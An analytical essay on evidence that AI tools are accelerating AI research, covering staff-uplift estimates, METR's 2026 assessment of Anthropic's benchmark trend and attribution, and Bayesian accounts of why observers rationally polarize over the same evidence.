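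The estimate is more sensitive to how much of the code is useful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise becomes 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimates fall to between 1.8 and 2.1. Nate Rush of METR suggested that the increase in real code might be closer to 2.5-fold, which would give an uplift of about 1.6 under the same formula. Demirer and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because the developers they studied wrote about 8.4 times as many lines after adopting interactive agents but released only 20% more. Still, researchers can learn from code they run once and never release, so releases may be a poor measure of research.

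In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent gave an even higher estimate, reporting about four times as much output with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, but METR suspects that people who answer such surveys think of their new mix of work instead. In the example above, that would raise the answer from 1.37 to 3.7. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than four.

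According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold uplift would require Anthropic to value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. The post describes this as very unlikely and estimates the uplift at a factor of about 1.55, with low confidence. Having four times as many employees would be worth less than having them work four times as fast, because people working in parallel cannot divide up all the work.

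Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up staff would overstate how much it speeds up research. Faster staff still have to wait for computing power to run experiments, and other parts of the work can become bottlenecks. At Anthropic, people could not review code as fast as AI systems helped produce it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people still made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

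Redwood Research offers a rough conversion from staff uplift to research pace:

research pace = (staff uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

It also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from this research and one-third from larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. With computing power held constant, the estimates above convert as follows.

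| Basis for the estimate | Staff uplift | Research pace | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the work done ten times as fast | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Kwa's calculation from merged code | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |

On this conversion, a developer could do almost a third of their work ten times as fast while AI progress sped up by only 13%. Redwood Research is unsure of the exponents. If the exponent on staff uplift were 0.3 instead of 0.55, with the other exponent adjusted to match, a fourfold uplift would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.3. If it were 0.7, the factor would be 2.1.

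People can therefore agree on staff uplift and still disagree about its effect. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or around 40 if the poll's figure is right. Redwood Research thinks an uplift of about 5 would be enough. Reaching either uplift would not show that the feedback is self-sustaining, because converting uplift into pace describes only one moment and leaves out how much harder improvements become to find.

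## How the same evidence can rationally push people apart

Both camps found something to cite in the trials and surveys of coding assistants, so someone who read all of them might become more confident in what they already believed. This pattern is sometimes a sign of irrationality, and many psychologists have read it that way, but people who follow Bayes' rule can also move in opposite directions on the same evidence.

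### Polarization and failure to converge

Evidence polarizes two people about a claim if it raises the higher of their probabilities and lowers the other, or if they start with the same probability and it moves them apart. People can disagree without polarizing. The strong-feedback and weak-feedback observers who read three laboratory reports never polarized, because each report raised both of their probabilities. Ada and Ben did polarize when releases beat the trend 60% of the time, because that record raised her probability and lowered his.

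Nielsen and Stewart note that evidence polarizes two people about a claim exactly when its likelihood ratio is above 1 for the person who becomes more confident and below 1 for the other. This follows from Bayes' rule in odds form. (Nielsen and Stewart's consensus-or-polarization law is about forecasts of all future events, not a single claim.) Two people can therefore polarize rationally if they can reasonably disagree about which way a piece of evidence points.

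### The death-penalty experiment

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies to read. One found that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. After reading both, supporters believed in deterrence more strongly and opponents believed in it less. Each group also found the study on its own side more convincing, and the two groups' ratings of the same studies differed by about 2.5 points on a 17-point scale.

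Lord, Ross and Lepper objected when people who had judged studies by a belief then used those studies to strengthen the same belief. They did not object to the ratings themselves, since it is reasonable to be suspicious of a study that reports a herbal cure for cancer. Ross later wrote with a colleague that polarization stood "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for handling new evidence.

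*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two strategies that would produce polarization. In the first, readers have opinions about the experts as well as about deterrence. When most experts are right, 90% of studies reach the true conclusion. When most experts are wrong, their leanings distort the research, and studies come out either way half the time. One study on each side then suggests that the experts are wrong, because the chance of such a split is 50% if they are wrong and only 18% if they are right. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure of deterrence and 80% sure that most experts reject it. Since the split is evidence against the experts, the supporter's confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%. The confidence of an opponent with the opposite beliefs falls from 20% to 12%.

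In the second strategy, readers consider four possible strengths of the deterrent effect and call the death penalty effective if the true strength is one of the upper two. One study reports a very strong effect and the other a very weak one. If the true effect were moderate, both studies would be wrong, so readers give more weight to the extremes, especially the one they already found more plausible. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, a supporter's confidence that the death penalty is effective rises from 80% to 85%, and an opponent's falls from 20% to 15%.

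Jern and colleagues argue that the 1979 experiment does not prove bias, because its results cannot rule out that participants reasoned in one of these ways. They do not claim that participants actually did. They also proved a general rule for people who agree on how all the relevant factors affect one another and differ only in their starting probabilities. If the other things these people disagree about affect the data only through the hypothesis, their beliefs must move in the same direction. If something else affects the data by a separate route, as the experts' leanings do, their beliefs may move in opposite directions. The rule applies equally to opposite moves that bring people closer together, so anyone who considers those reasonable cannot dismiss polarization as always irrational.

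Jern and colleagues then tested whether people behave this way, with 417 participants recruited online. Each participant saw how common four invented diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the first result named a common disease in the likelier class, and the second named a rare disease in the other class. A Bayesian would dismiss the second result and become more certain. Among participants who were reminded that both tests could not be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition where the results named only the classes. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain (40%), though participants were still more likely to become more certain than in the control condition. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support", since many participants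 did not respond as Bayes' rule requires.

### A company's report that AI doubled its pace

Disagreements about AI often also involve beliefs about whoever published the evidence. Suppose a company reports that AI has doubled its pace of progress. Ada and Ben agree on how likely the company would be to report this in each of four cases.

| | AI doubled the pace | AI did not double the pace |
|---|---|---|
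| The company's reports are reliable | 90% | 10% |
| The company's reports are unreliable | 40% | 80% |

The second row describes a company that reports what suits it. If AI has doubled the company's pace, the company may keep quiet to avoid helping competitors. If AI hasn't, the company may still announce a doubling to reassure investors.

Ada and Ben both start out 50% confident that AI doubled the pace, but Ada thinks the company is 80% likely to be reliable and Ben thinks it is 20% likely. For Ada, the report has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 if AI doubled the pace and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 if it did not. Her likelihood ratio is 3.3, so her confidence rises to 77%. For Ben, the two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.66. His likelihood ratio is 0.76, so his confidence falls to 43%.

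Their disagreement about AI comes entirely from their disagreement about the company. Both would move to 90% if they learned that the company was reliable, and to 33% if they learned that it was unreliable.

Ordinary distrust would not make Ben lower his estimate. If an unreliable company were equally likely to report a doubling whether or not it had happened, Ben would still move up to 58%, a smaller rise than Ada's. To move down, he has to think the report is more likely if no doubling happened. That is a strong suspicion, and a weak-feedback observer who lowers their estimate after a laboratory reports faster progress needs grounds for it. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that companies may keep quiet about real gains, but not that companies with nothing to report are more likely to announce a doubling.

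Suppose the company publishes more measurements of the same doubling. All are positive, and the chances in the table above apply to each one independently of the others.

| Positive reports | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 77% | 43% |
| 2 | 83% | 36% |
| 4 | 87% | 32% |
| 12 | 94% | 51% |
| 24 | 99% | 81% |

Ben's probability falls over the first four reports and then starts to rise. A reliable company would report a real doubling 90% of the time, while an unreliable one would invent a doubling 80% of the time, so an unbroken run of positive reports fits the first case slightly better. This small difference eventually outweighs Ben's distrust, but he needs a dozen independent reports to get back to his starting probability.

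### Why whole camps move apart

It is harder to explain why believers as a group move one way and doubters the other. If trust in companies had nothing to do with opinions about AI, some pairs of people would move apart and others closer together, and on average the two camps would get no further apart. In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) attribute this group pattern to earlier evidence of the same kind, which has already sorted people into camps.

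Ada and Ben's different levels of trust in the company produced both their opinions after the first report and their reactions to the second. In the table, the first report leaves Ada a believer at 77% and Ben a doubter at 43%, and the second moves them to 83% and 36%. Someone who met them between the two reports could think each had bent the second one to fit their opinion.

Benoît and Dubra apply this to a 1991 study by the psychologist Scott Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a real false alarm that put US forces on heightened readiness for three minutes. Supporters became more convinced that deterrence made the country safer, and opponents more convinced that it did not. The incident could reasonably count either way, because a warning system had failed but the safeguards had worked. Most participants already knew of it. Those who thought safeguards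 mattered most would already have supported deterrence for that reason, and more detail about working safeguards would have reassured them further.

The theory predicts that two camps will not polarize over an unfamiliar kind of evidence, because the beliefs that determine how people interpret it did not shape their earlier opinions. It also predicts more polarization among experts who know the same body of evidence and among people with strong opinions, two patterns that researchers have often treated as especially clear signs of bias. In the AI debate, another company's productivity survey should push the camps further apart than a new kind of evidence such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, unless readers judge the assessment mainly by how much they trust Anthropic.

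### Shifts that people can foresee

Neither Ada nor Ben could have known beforehand which way they would move. If the company had reported no doubling, Ada would have fallen to 21% and Ben would have risen to 60%. Ada gave the positive report a 52% chance, so her expected probability after the report was 0.52 × 77% + 0.48 × 21%, or 50%, which is where she started. Ben gave it a 58% chance, and his expected probability was also 50%. For every standard Bayesian, the expected probability after seeing evidence equals the current one, so they cannot expect to become more confident on average. This rule is called the martingale property or Reflection.

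In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that people can often predict which way their opinions will move. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that most students at Harvard rejected. Cohen had no opinion about it but could have predicted the one he would form at either place. A graduate choosing today between an AI laboratory and an economics department might similarly predict their future opinion about self-sustaining feedback in AI research. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst accepts that standard Bayesian models explain lasting disagreement and opposite reactions to evidence, but argues that they cannot explain predictable shifts like these.

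Dorst's explanation depends on *ambiguous evidence*, which leaves a person reasonably unsure how they should respond to it. Weak evidence calls for only a small change of opinion, but it is unambiguous if the person knows exactly how small that change should be.

His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin toss has determined whether she sees a string that can be completed (heads) or one that can't (tails). If she finds a word, such as "planet", she knows she should be certain that the coin landed heads. If she finds none, she may wonder whether she has missed something obvious, so she is unsure how confident she should be.

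Suppose Haley finds half of the words that exist. A standard Bayesian who finds nothing moves to one-third confidence that there is a word, whether or not there is one. Dorst supposes that strings with a completion also look slightly more like words, and that Haley responds to this without being able to tell for certain that she has noticed it.

| Case | Chance | Standard Bayesian's probability of heads | Haley's probability in Dorst's model |
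|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Haley knows the coin is fair, yet she can expect her probability of heads to rise by about 8 points on average. Her probability is still as close to the truth as the standard Bayesian's in two of the cases and closer in the third. The average rises because she gains more accuracy when the coin lands heads than when it lands tails.

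Dorst calls an update rational if the person expects to decide at least as well with it as without it, whatever decision they face. If people can always be sure what they ought to think, an update passes this test only if it obeys the martingale property. When the evidence is ambiguous, an update can pass the test and still move people's opinions in a direction they can foresee.

Many small shifts can add up to a large one. Suppose Haley works through 100 of these puzzles, each with its own coin. At first she gives a 46% chance that more than half of the coins landed heads. In a typical run she finds 25 words and gives each of the other coins a one-third or two-thirds chance of having landed heads. If she treats the coins as independent, she ends up about 97% confident that more than half landed heads, and she could have predicted this before she began. She expects each search to make her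 more accurate, although at the outset she would expect the 100 searches together to mislead her about the total number of heads.

People who look for flaws in a study are doing the same kind of search. If they find a flaw, they know to discount the study, but if they don't, they cannot tell whether it is sound or they missed something. Dorst argues that people are better at finding flaws in evidence against their own views, so they have good reason to spend more time examining that evidence. A strong-feedback observer may quickly see that METR's first trial tested tools that developers have since replaced, while a weak-feedback observer may quickly see why Anthropic's staff might overestimate their own speed. Both criticisms are fair. The expected effect of one search can be tiny; in one of Dorst's examples, the average falls from 25% to 24.2%. But in his simulations, two groups that repeatedly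 chose which studies to examine this way ended up with very different beliefs.

### The word-search experiment

Dorst recruited 250 people online to test the idea and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. They did word searches like Haley's, with a completion meaning heads for one group and tails for the other. Each person did four tasks, each with a new coin. Average confidence in heads started at about 50% and ended at 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second.

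A control condition used marbles instead of words to check whether people were merely underreacting to weak evidence. For one group, heads meant that an urn held one black marble and one of another colour, while tails meant that it held no black marbles. Drawing a black marble proved heads, and drawing any other marble should have lowered confidence in heads to one-third, so the evidence was often weak but never ambiguous. The other group had the meanings of heads and tails swapped. Average confidence in heads was 54.6% in one group and 48.1% in the other. The gap was 6 points with marbles and 21 with words, and the 95% interval for the difference between these gaps ran from 7 to 23 points. Five of Dorst's six main predictions held up statistically. The sixth was that the first word-search group would end higher than the matching marble group, but that difference was not significant.

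The experiment shows that Dorst could predict how people's opinions would change, but not that they could have predicted it themselves. It is weaker evidence that people changed their opinions rationally. When a string had no completion, average confidence that it had one stayed close to 50%, although it should have fallen to one-third under both models in the table. The same result would also occur if people ignored failed searches.

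Dorst's model requires people to pick up hints from words they miss. Participants who said they had found no word were on average 42% confident that there was one when there was, and 39% confident when there was not, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference grew to 52% against 45%, and became statistically significant, when he counted everyone who was less than 100% confident as not having found a word. Dorst had not planned this comparison, and it treats people who found a word but reported 95% confidence as having missed it, which would raise the 52% figure even if nobody had picked up any hints.

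### Objections to Dorst's account

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard view. It argues that Haley should have a prior over every combination of what she might observe and whether there is a word. Noticing that a string looks like a word is one such observation, and she should update on it. On this view, the ambiguity comes from gaps in her prior, and if the prior were complete, her average probability could not drift. The essay accepts that real people's opinions drift because nobody can keep track of so many probabilities, but it considers this a failure of rationality.

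Dorst replies that this objection assumes anyone who can tell two cases apart can do so with certainty. He thinks Haley can respond to a hint without knowing it, just as people can be humble without knowing it. Both sides agree that opinions drift because people have limits, but they disagree about whether someone who responds as well as those limits allow is rational. Dorst's experiment cannot settle that disagreement.

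A reader's comment on the essay proposes a bet against someone like Haley, whose probability of heads will rise to 52% on average. Before the search, the bettor buys two tickets from her: one for 50 cents that pays a dollar on heads, and one for 48 cents, delivered after the search, that pays a dollar on tails. The bettor would then pay 98 cents for a guaranteed dollar. But Haley would refuse to sell the second ticket at that price, because before the search she thinks it is worth 50 cents. If she is instead offered 48 cents for a tails ticket after the search, she will sell only if her probability of tails is below 48%. In Dorst's model, this happens only when the coin landed heads, which makes the ticket worthless.

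The bet works better for the buyer if he always pays whatever Haley considers fair at the time. In the model, she would sell a tails ticket for 67 cents when it pays a dollar, and for either 33 cents or nothing when it pays nothing. She would lose about 8 cents per round on average, though not in every round. Haley could work this out beforehand and refuse to trade on those terms, even though each sale would seem fair to her when she made it. Dorst's guarantee against sure losses covers bets whose terms are fixed in advance.

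A long series of searches also cannot pass Dorst's original test, because Haley would not want to use her final opinion to make her initial decisions. He therefore weakens the test, so that each step only has to improve her decisions about the questions she cares about. He also supposes that she forgets each string of letters after judging it, which removes her doubt about how she should have responded but leaves her with the probability she had reached. Dorst points out that everyone forgets details and that this is not always irrational. But he suspects that the large shifts would disappear if each step also had to improve her judgment of what it was rational to think. His case for small foreseeable shifts is therefore stronger than his case for large ones.

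The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that it is reasonable to examine surprising studies more closely, but that people who know they have done so should allow for having found more flaws on one side. Dorst answers that this correction works only if they know what to conclude when they find no flaw. Even so, a reader who has spent a day on one side's studies and ten minutes on the other's can improve by spending more time on the second set.

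### Two other meanings of ambiguity

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) models people who interpret each unclear signal according to their current belief, then update as if their interpretation were the signal. Their current belief therefore counts twice, once when they interpret the signal and again when they update on it.

Suppose Ada and Ben each start out 50% confident that AI research has self-sustaining feedback, and read the same seven reports. One clearly favours the claim and multiplies the odds by 1.5, one clearly opposes it and divides them by 1.5, and five are unclear. Ada reads the favourable report first and the unfavourable one last, while Ben reads them the other way round. Each interprets the unclear reports as agreeing with the first report they read. If they give these interpretations the same weight as clear reports,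 Ada ends at 88% and Ben at 12%. Bayesians who treated the unclear reports as uninformative would end at 50%.

This method loses information but saves effort, because people only have to remember their interpretations. In *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence*, a 2013 version of the work, Fryer and colleagues showed that such a rule is the best available to people with this kind of memory if they care little enough about the future. They also ran an online experiment in which people interpreted summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty, and the results were consistent with the model.

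The other idea is that a person may have several priors and be unable to choose among them. Suppose Ada thinks the probability of self-sustaining feedback could be anything from 10% to 90%. She is offered a bet that wins if a fair coin lands heads and feedback is self-sustaining, or if the coin lands tails and feedback is not. Under each of her priors, the chance of winning is 50%. But once she sees the coin land heads, she wins only if feedback is self-sustaining, so her chance could be anything from 10% to 90%. The same range applies if it lands tails. Nielsen and Stewart use an example of this kind to compare one person with many priors to two people with one each. If Ada's only prior were 90% and Ben's were 10%, they would agree about the bet until the coin landed and then be 80 points apart.

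Suppose the bet wins $1.20 or loses $1. Before the toss, Ada expects to gain 10 cents. If she judges bets by her least favourable prior, she will refuse this one after seeing the coin, because under that prior she expects to lose 78 cents. Looking at the coin would therefore make her turn down a bet she now thinks is good, so she might prefer not to look.

In *Polarization and Ambiguity* (2013), the economists Sandeep Baliga, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff used this kind of ambiguity to explain polarization. They proved that two standard Bayesians cannot polarize if they agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and no side belief affects that likelihood. But people who are averse to ambiguity can polarize, because they choose their predictions partly to protect themselves in case an unfavourable prior is right. Dorst objects that such models fail his test, since people can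 expect new evidence to make their decisions worse.

### Telling bias from rational polarization

These accounts make different predictions about people who read the same reports on AI progress.

| Account | How readers move apart | What should bring them together |
|---|---|---|
| Side beliefs (Jern and colleagues; Benoît and Dubra) | They disagree about what a familiar kind of report indicates | Evidence about the side belief, such as an audit of the company |
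| Ambiguous evidence (Dorst) | They drift in a foreseeable direction as they look for flaws in opposing studies | Showing each other the flaws they found |
| Stored interpretations (Fryer and colleagues) | They count unclear reports as support for whatever they believed when they read them | Rereading the original reports |
| Several priors (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff) | They protect themselves against different errors | Evidence strong enough to make hedging unnecessary |

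Polarization alone therefore does not show bias, and neither does a low opinion of the other side's studies. A better test is to ask readers, before a report comes out, how they would respond to each possible result. Readers who would move their estimate in the same direction whatever the result are breaking Bayes' rule. A doubter does this by lowering their estimate either way, dismissing a report of a doubling as marketing and accepting a report of no doubling as an honest admission. A believer does it by raising their estimate either way, taking a report of a doubling as proof and a report of no doubling as modesty.

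Readers' trust in the source should also be fairly stable. In the example, Ada's trust in the company falls from 80% to 77% if it reports a doubling and rises to 83% if it does not. If her trust fell from 80% to 20% after an unwelcome report, the report could not justify the change. Researchers could also give the same reports to different readers in different orders. Order should not matter to a standard Bayesian, so readers whose final opinions depend on which report they saw first are probably remembering how they interpreted the reports instead of the evidence in them.

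Dorst's account is the hardest to distinguish from bias, because it allows beliefs to drift in a foreseeable direction. But Dorst also says that each search for flaws should make people more accurate, which researchers can test using narrower questions with known answers. They could, for example, plant flaws in some studies of coding tools and ask readers how likely each study is to be flawed, before and after examining it. If readers become more confident without becoming more accurate, ambiguity does not justify the drift. Dorst also cites experiments in which telling people to be unbiased did not stop them from polarizing, while getting them to examine both sides equally did. Weak-feedback and strong-feedback observers could both try this by spending as long on the flaws in METR's 2025 trial as on those in Anthropic's staff poll.

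## The 2026 evidence that AI research at leading labs has sped up

Studies of coding assistants measure how fast people work, which is only loosely connected to how fast AI improves. METR looked at the pace of improvement itself in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The public part of the assessment is fairly strong evidence for the speed-up claim. It is weaker evidence for the attribution claim, because METR could not publish most of its reasons, and weaker still for self-sustaining feedback.

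### What METR saw at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

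Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own test scores for them. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

Anthropic could redact anything not already public. In return, METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could cause it to lose access to companies in future. A sceptic might therefore suspect that METR was too gentle, but it is not obvious which conclusion Anthropic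 would have preferred, because a finding of rapid acceleration could impress investors but also alarm regulators.

### How much faster benchmark scores are rising

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. An index of this kind gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses these numbers to fit the test results as closely as possible. In a standard version,

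expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s measures how sharply results on a benchmark rise with ability. Models that took different tests can then share one scale.

The next step is to plot each model's score against a date. For unreleased models, Brinsa reports, METR could use the day on which most Anthropic employees gained access. A trend that bends in October 2025 has the form

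AECI = a + b × t + c × (time since October 2025, or zero before then)

The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it, so the acceleration is (b + c)/b. METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread in which a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If the ratio is 1.9, the earlier trend was about 15 points a year, so Anthropic recently made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

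The interval covers chance variation under one method of analysis. Across the other methods METR tried, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

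The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that part of its later rise was catching up. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the combined trend a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress.

A trend can also jump instead of bending. Anthropic's Mythos models reportedly belong to a new tier, larger than its previous flagship line, Opus. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, suggested that extra computing power might have caused a temporary leap, after which progress would return to a slower pace. If the earlier trend was 15 points a year, a single jump of 14 points and a bend to 29 points a year would both produce a gain of 29 points in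 the first year. The second year's gain would be 15 points after the jump and 29 after the bend.

According to dprkay, METR's data count against a jump alone but fit a jump combined with a steeper slope. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the change in slope starts ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to use it, the ratio is 1.69. Overall, dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

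A slope over one year also depends heavily on a few scores at each end. If the scores of Anthropic's newest models were three points too high relative to those of October 2025, the recent slope would be 26 points a year instead of 29, and the ratio would fall to 1.7. Such errors become more likely as benchmarks saturate, because near the maximum score a tiny difference in results can imply a large difference in ability. Epoch AI has changed its own index partly to deal with uncertainty in the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which gives better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models.

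### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Epoch AI analyzed the trend in its own index and found that scores for the best models from any developer began rising roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This earlier speedup is independent evidence that AI progress can accelerate sharply, and it came before coding agents were good enough to have caused it.

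METR has also tested public models itself. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Their finding supports the speed-up claim without relying on Anthropic's private scores, although the difficulty of measurement affects both sets of results.

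In an August study for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, rather than benchmarks, for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. Such records are a useful check on benchmark scores because developers cannot easily tune a model to make more real discoveries. But discoveries can also increase because more people use a model, even if its abilities have not changed. Only the records on algorithms relate closely to the attribution claim, since some new algorithms make AI cheaper to train or run.

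The main challenge to the speed-up claim comes from other companies' data on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. An extrapolation for the best models on 1 September gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

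A large gap in level is not by itself evidence against a speed-up. If both measures doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would mean that performance on real work was about 20 months behind benchmark performance but improving equally fast. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than these forecasts implied, so the gap was widening. This is compatible with METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks at a different company, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. An observer who defines AI capabilities by performance on messy work can therefore accept the AECI trend and still have good reason to doubt that capabilities have sped up as much.

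### Anthropic's own reports and its threshold

Anthropic had already been publishing its own judgements about acceleration before METR's visit. METR reviewed the company's February risk report, criticised its staff survey, and also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

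By August, partial automation had become the main issue. In its next risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating. The private version that METR read was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic also considered a factor above 2 plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

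In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, "dramatic acceleration" means that the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text.

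This conclusion is reasonable but depends on small differences. If one reads METR's interval for the AECI slope as a probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is only about 40%. But the policy also counts acceleration that the company only expects. The second condition is easier to meet than the attribution claim, because AI can be a plausible cause without being the main one. Crossing the threshold would therefore be strong evidence for the speed-up claim, some evidence for the attribution claim, and no direct evidence about whether the feedback sustains itself.

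### What the attribution to AI rests on

METR guesses that AI was causing most of the acceleration as of autumn 2026, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks that other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

One publicly stated reason relies on elimination. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The strength of this argument depends on how complete the list of alternatives is, and an input that grew at a constant rate cannot explain a change in pace. Steady hiring, for example, is already part of the earlier trend, so hiring could explain the acceleration only if it sped up.

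Not all the staff METR interviewed credited AI with the speedup. dprkay counts two who credited hiring among the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment. One ranked it as the main cause, and the other put it in the top two. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

Outsiders have to treat the rest of METR's case as testimony. Suppose two readers each start with 50% credence that AI caused most of the acceleration. The first thinks METR would reach that conclusion 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4, so METR's conclusion raises this reader's credence to 80%. The second thinks the private evidence was so unclear that METR would reach the same conclusion 40% of the time even if it were false. This lowers the ratio to 2, and the second reader's credence rises only to 67%. More AECI scores would not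 resolve their disagreement, which is about how well METR could interpret the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responds to the assessment by looking at each company's trend separately, and offers an explanation for the speed-up other than AI. The 2024 break was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models show no break that year but a similar one in late 2025. If coding agents had caused this second break on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it originally did. Instead, each company sped up once, by a factor of about 2. The writer therefore suggests that Anthropic may simply have been late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

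This objection lowers the likelihood ratio of the AECI result. Suppose an observer gave a twofold break a 60% probability if AI had become a major contributor to research and a 10% probability otherwise, for a ratio of 6. OpenAI's experience shows that such breaks can happen without much help from AI. If the observer raises the second probability from 10% to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5.

METR could test this explanation better than outsiders could, because it saw internal data on reinforcement learning and on the computing power used in each part of training. It also accepts that non-AI factors played a part in late 2025, when the break occurred, so it and nostalgebraist disagree mainly about what has kept progress fast since then. The public scores cannot settle that, because OpenAI's trend also kept its steeper slope after its own break.

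Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but argues that METR left out an input, the computing power used for experiments rather than for training finished models. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing.

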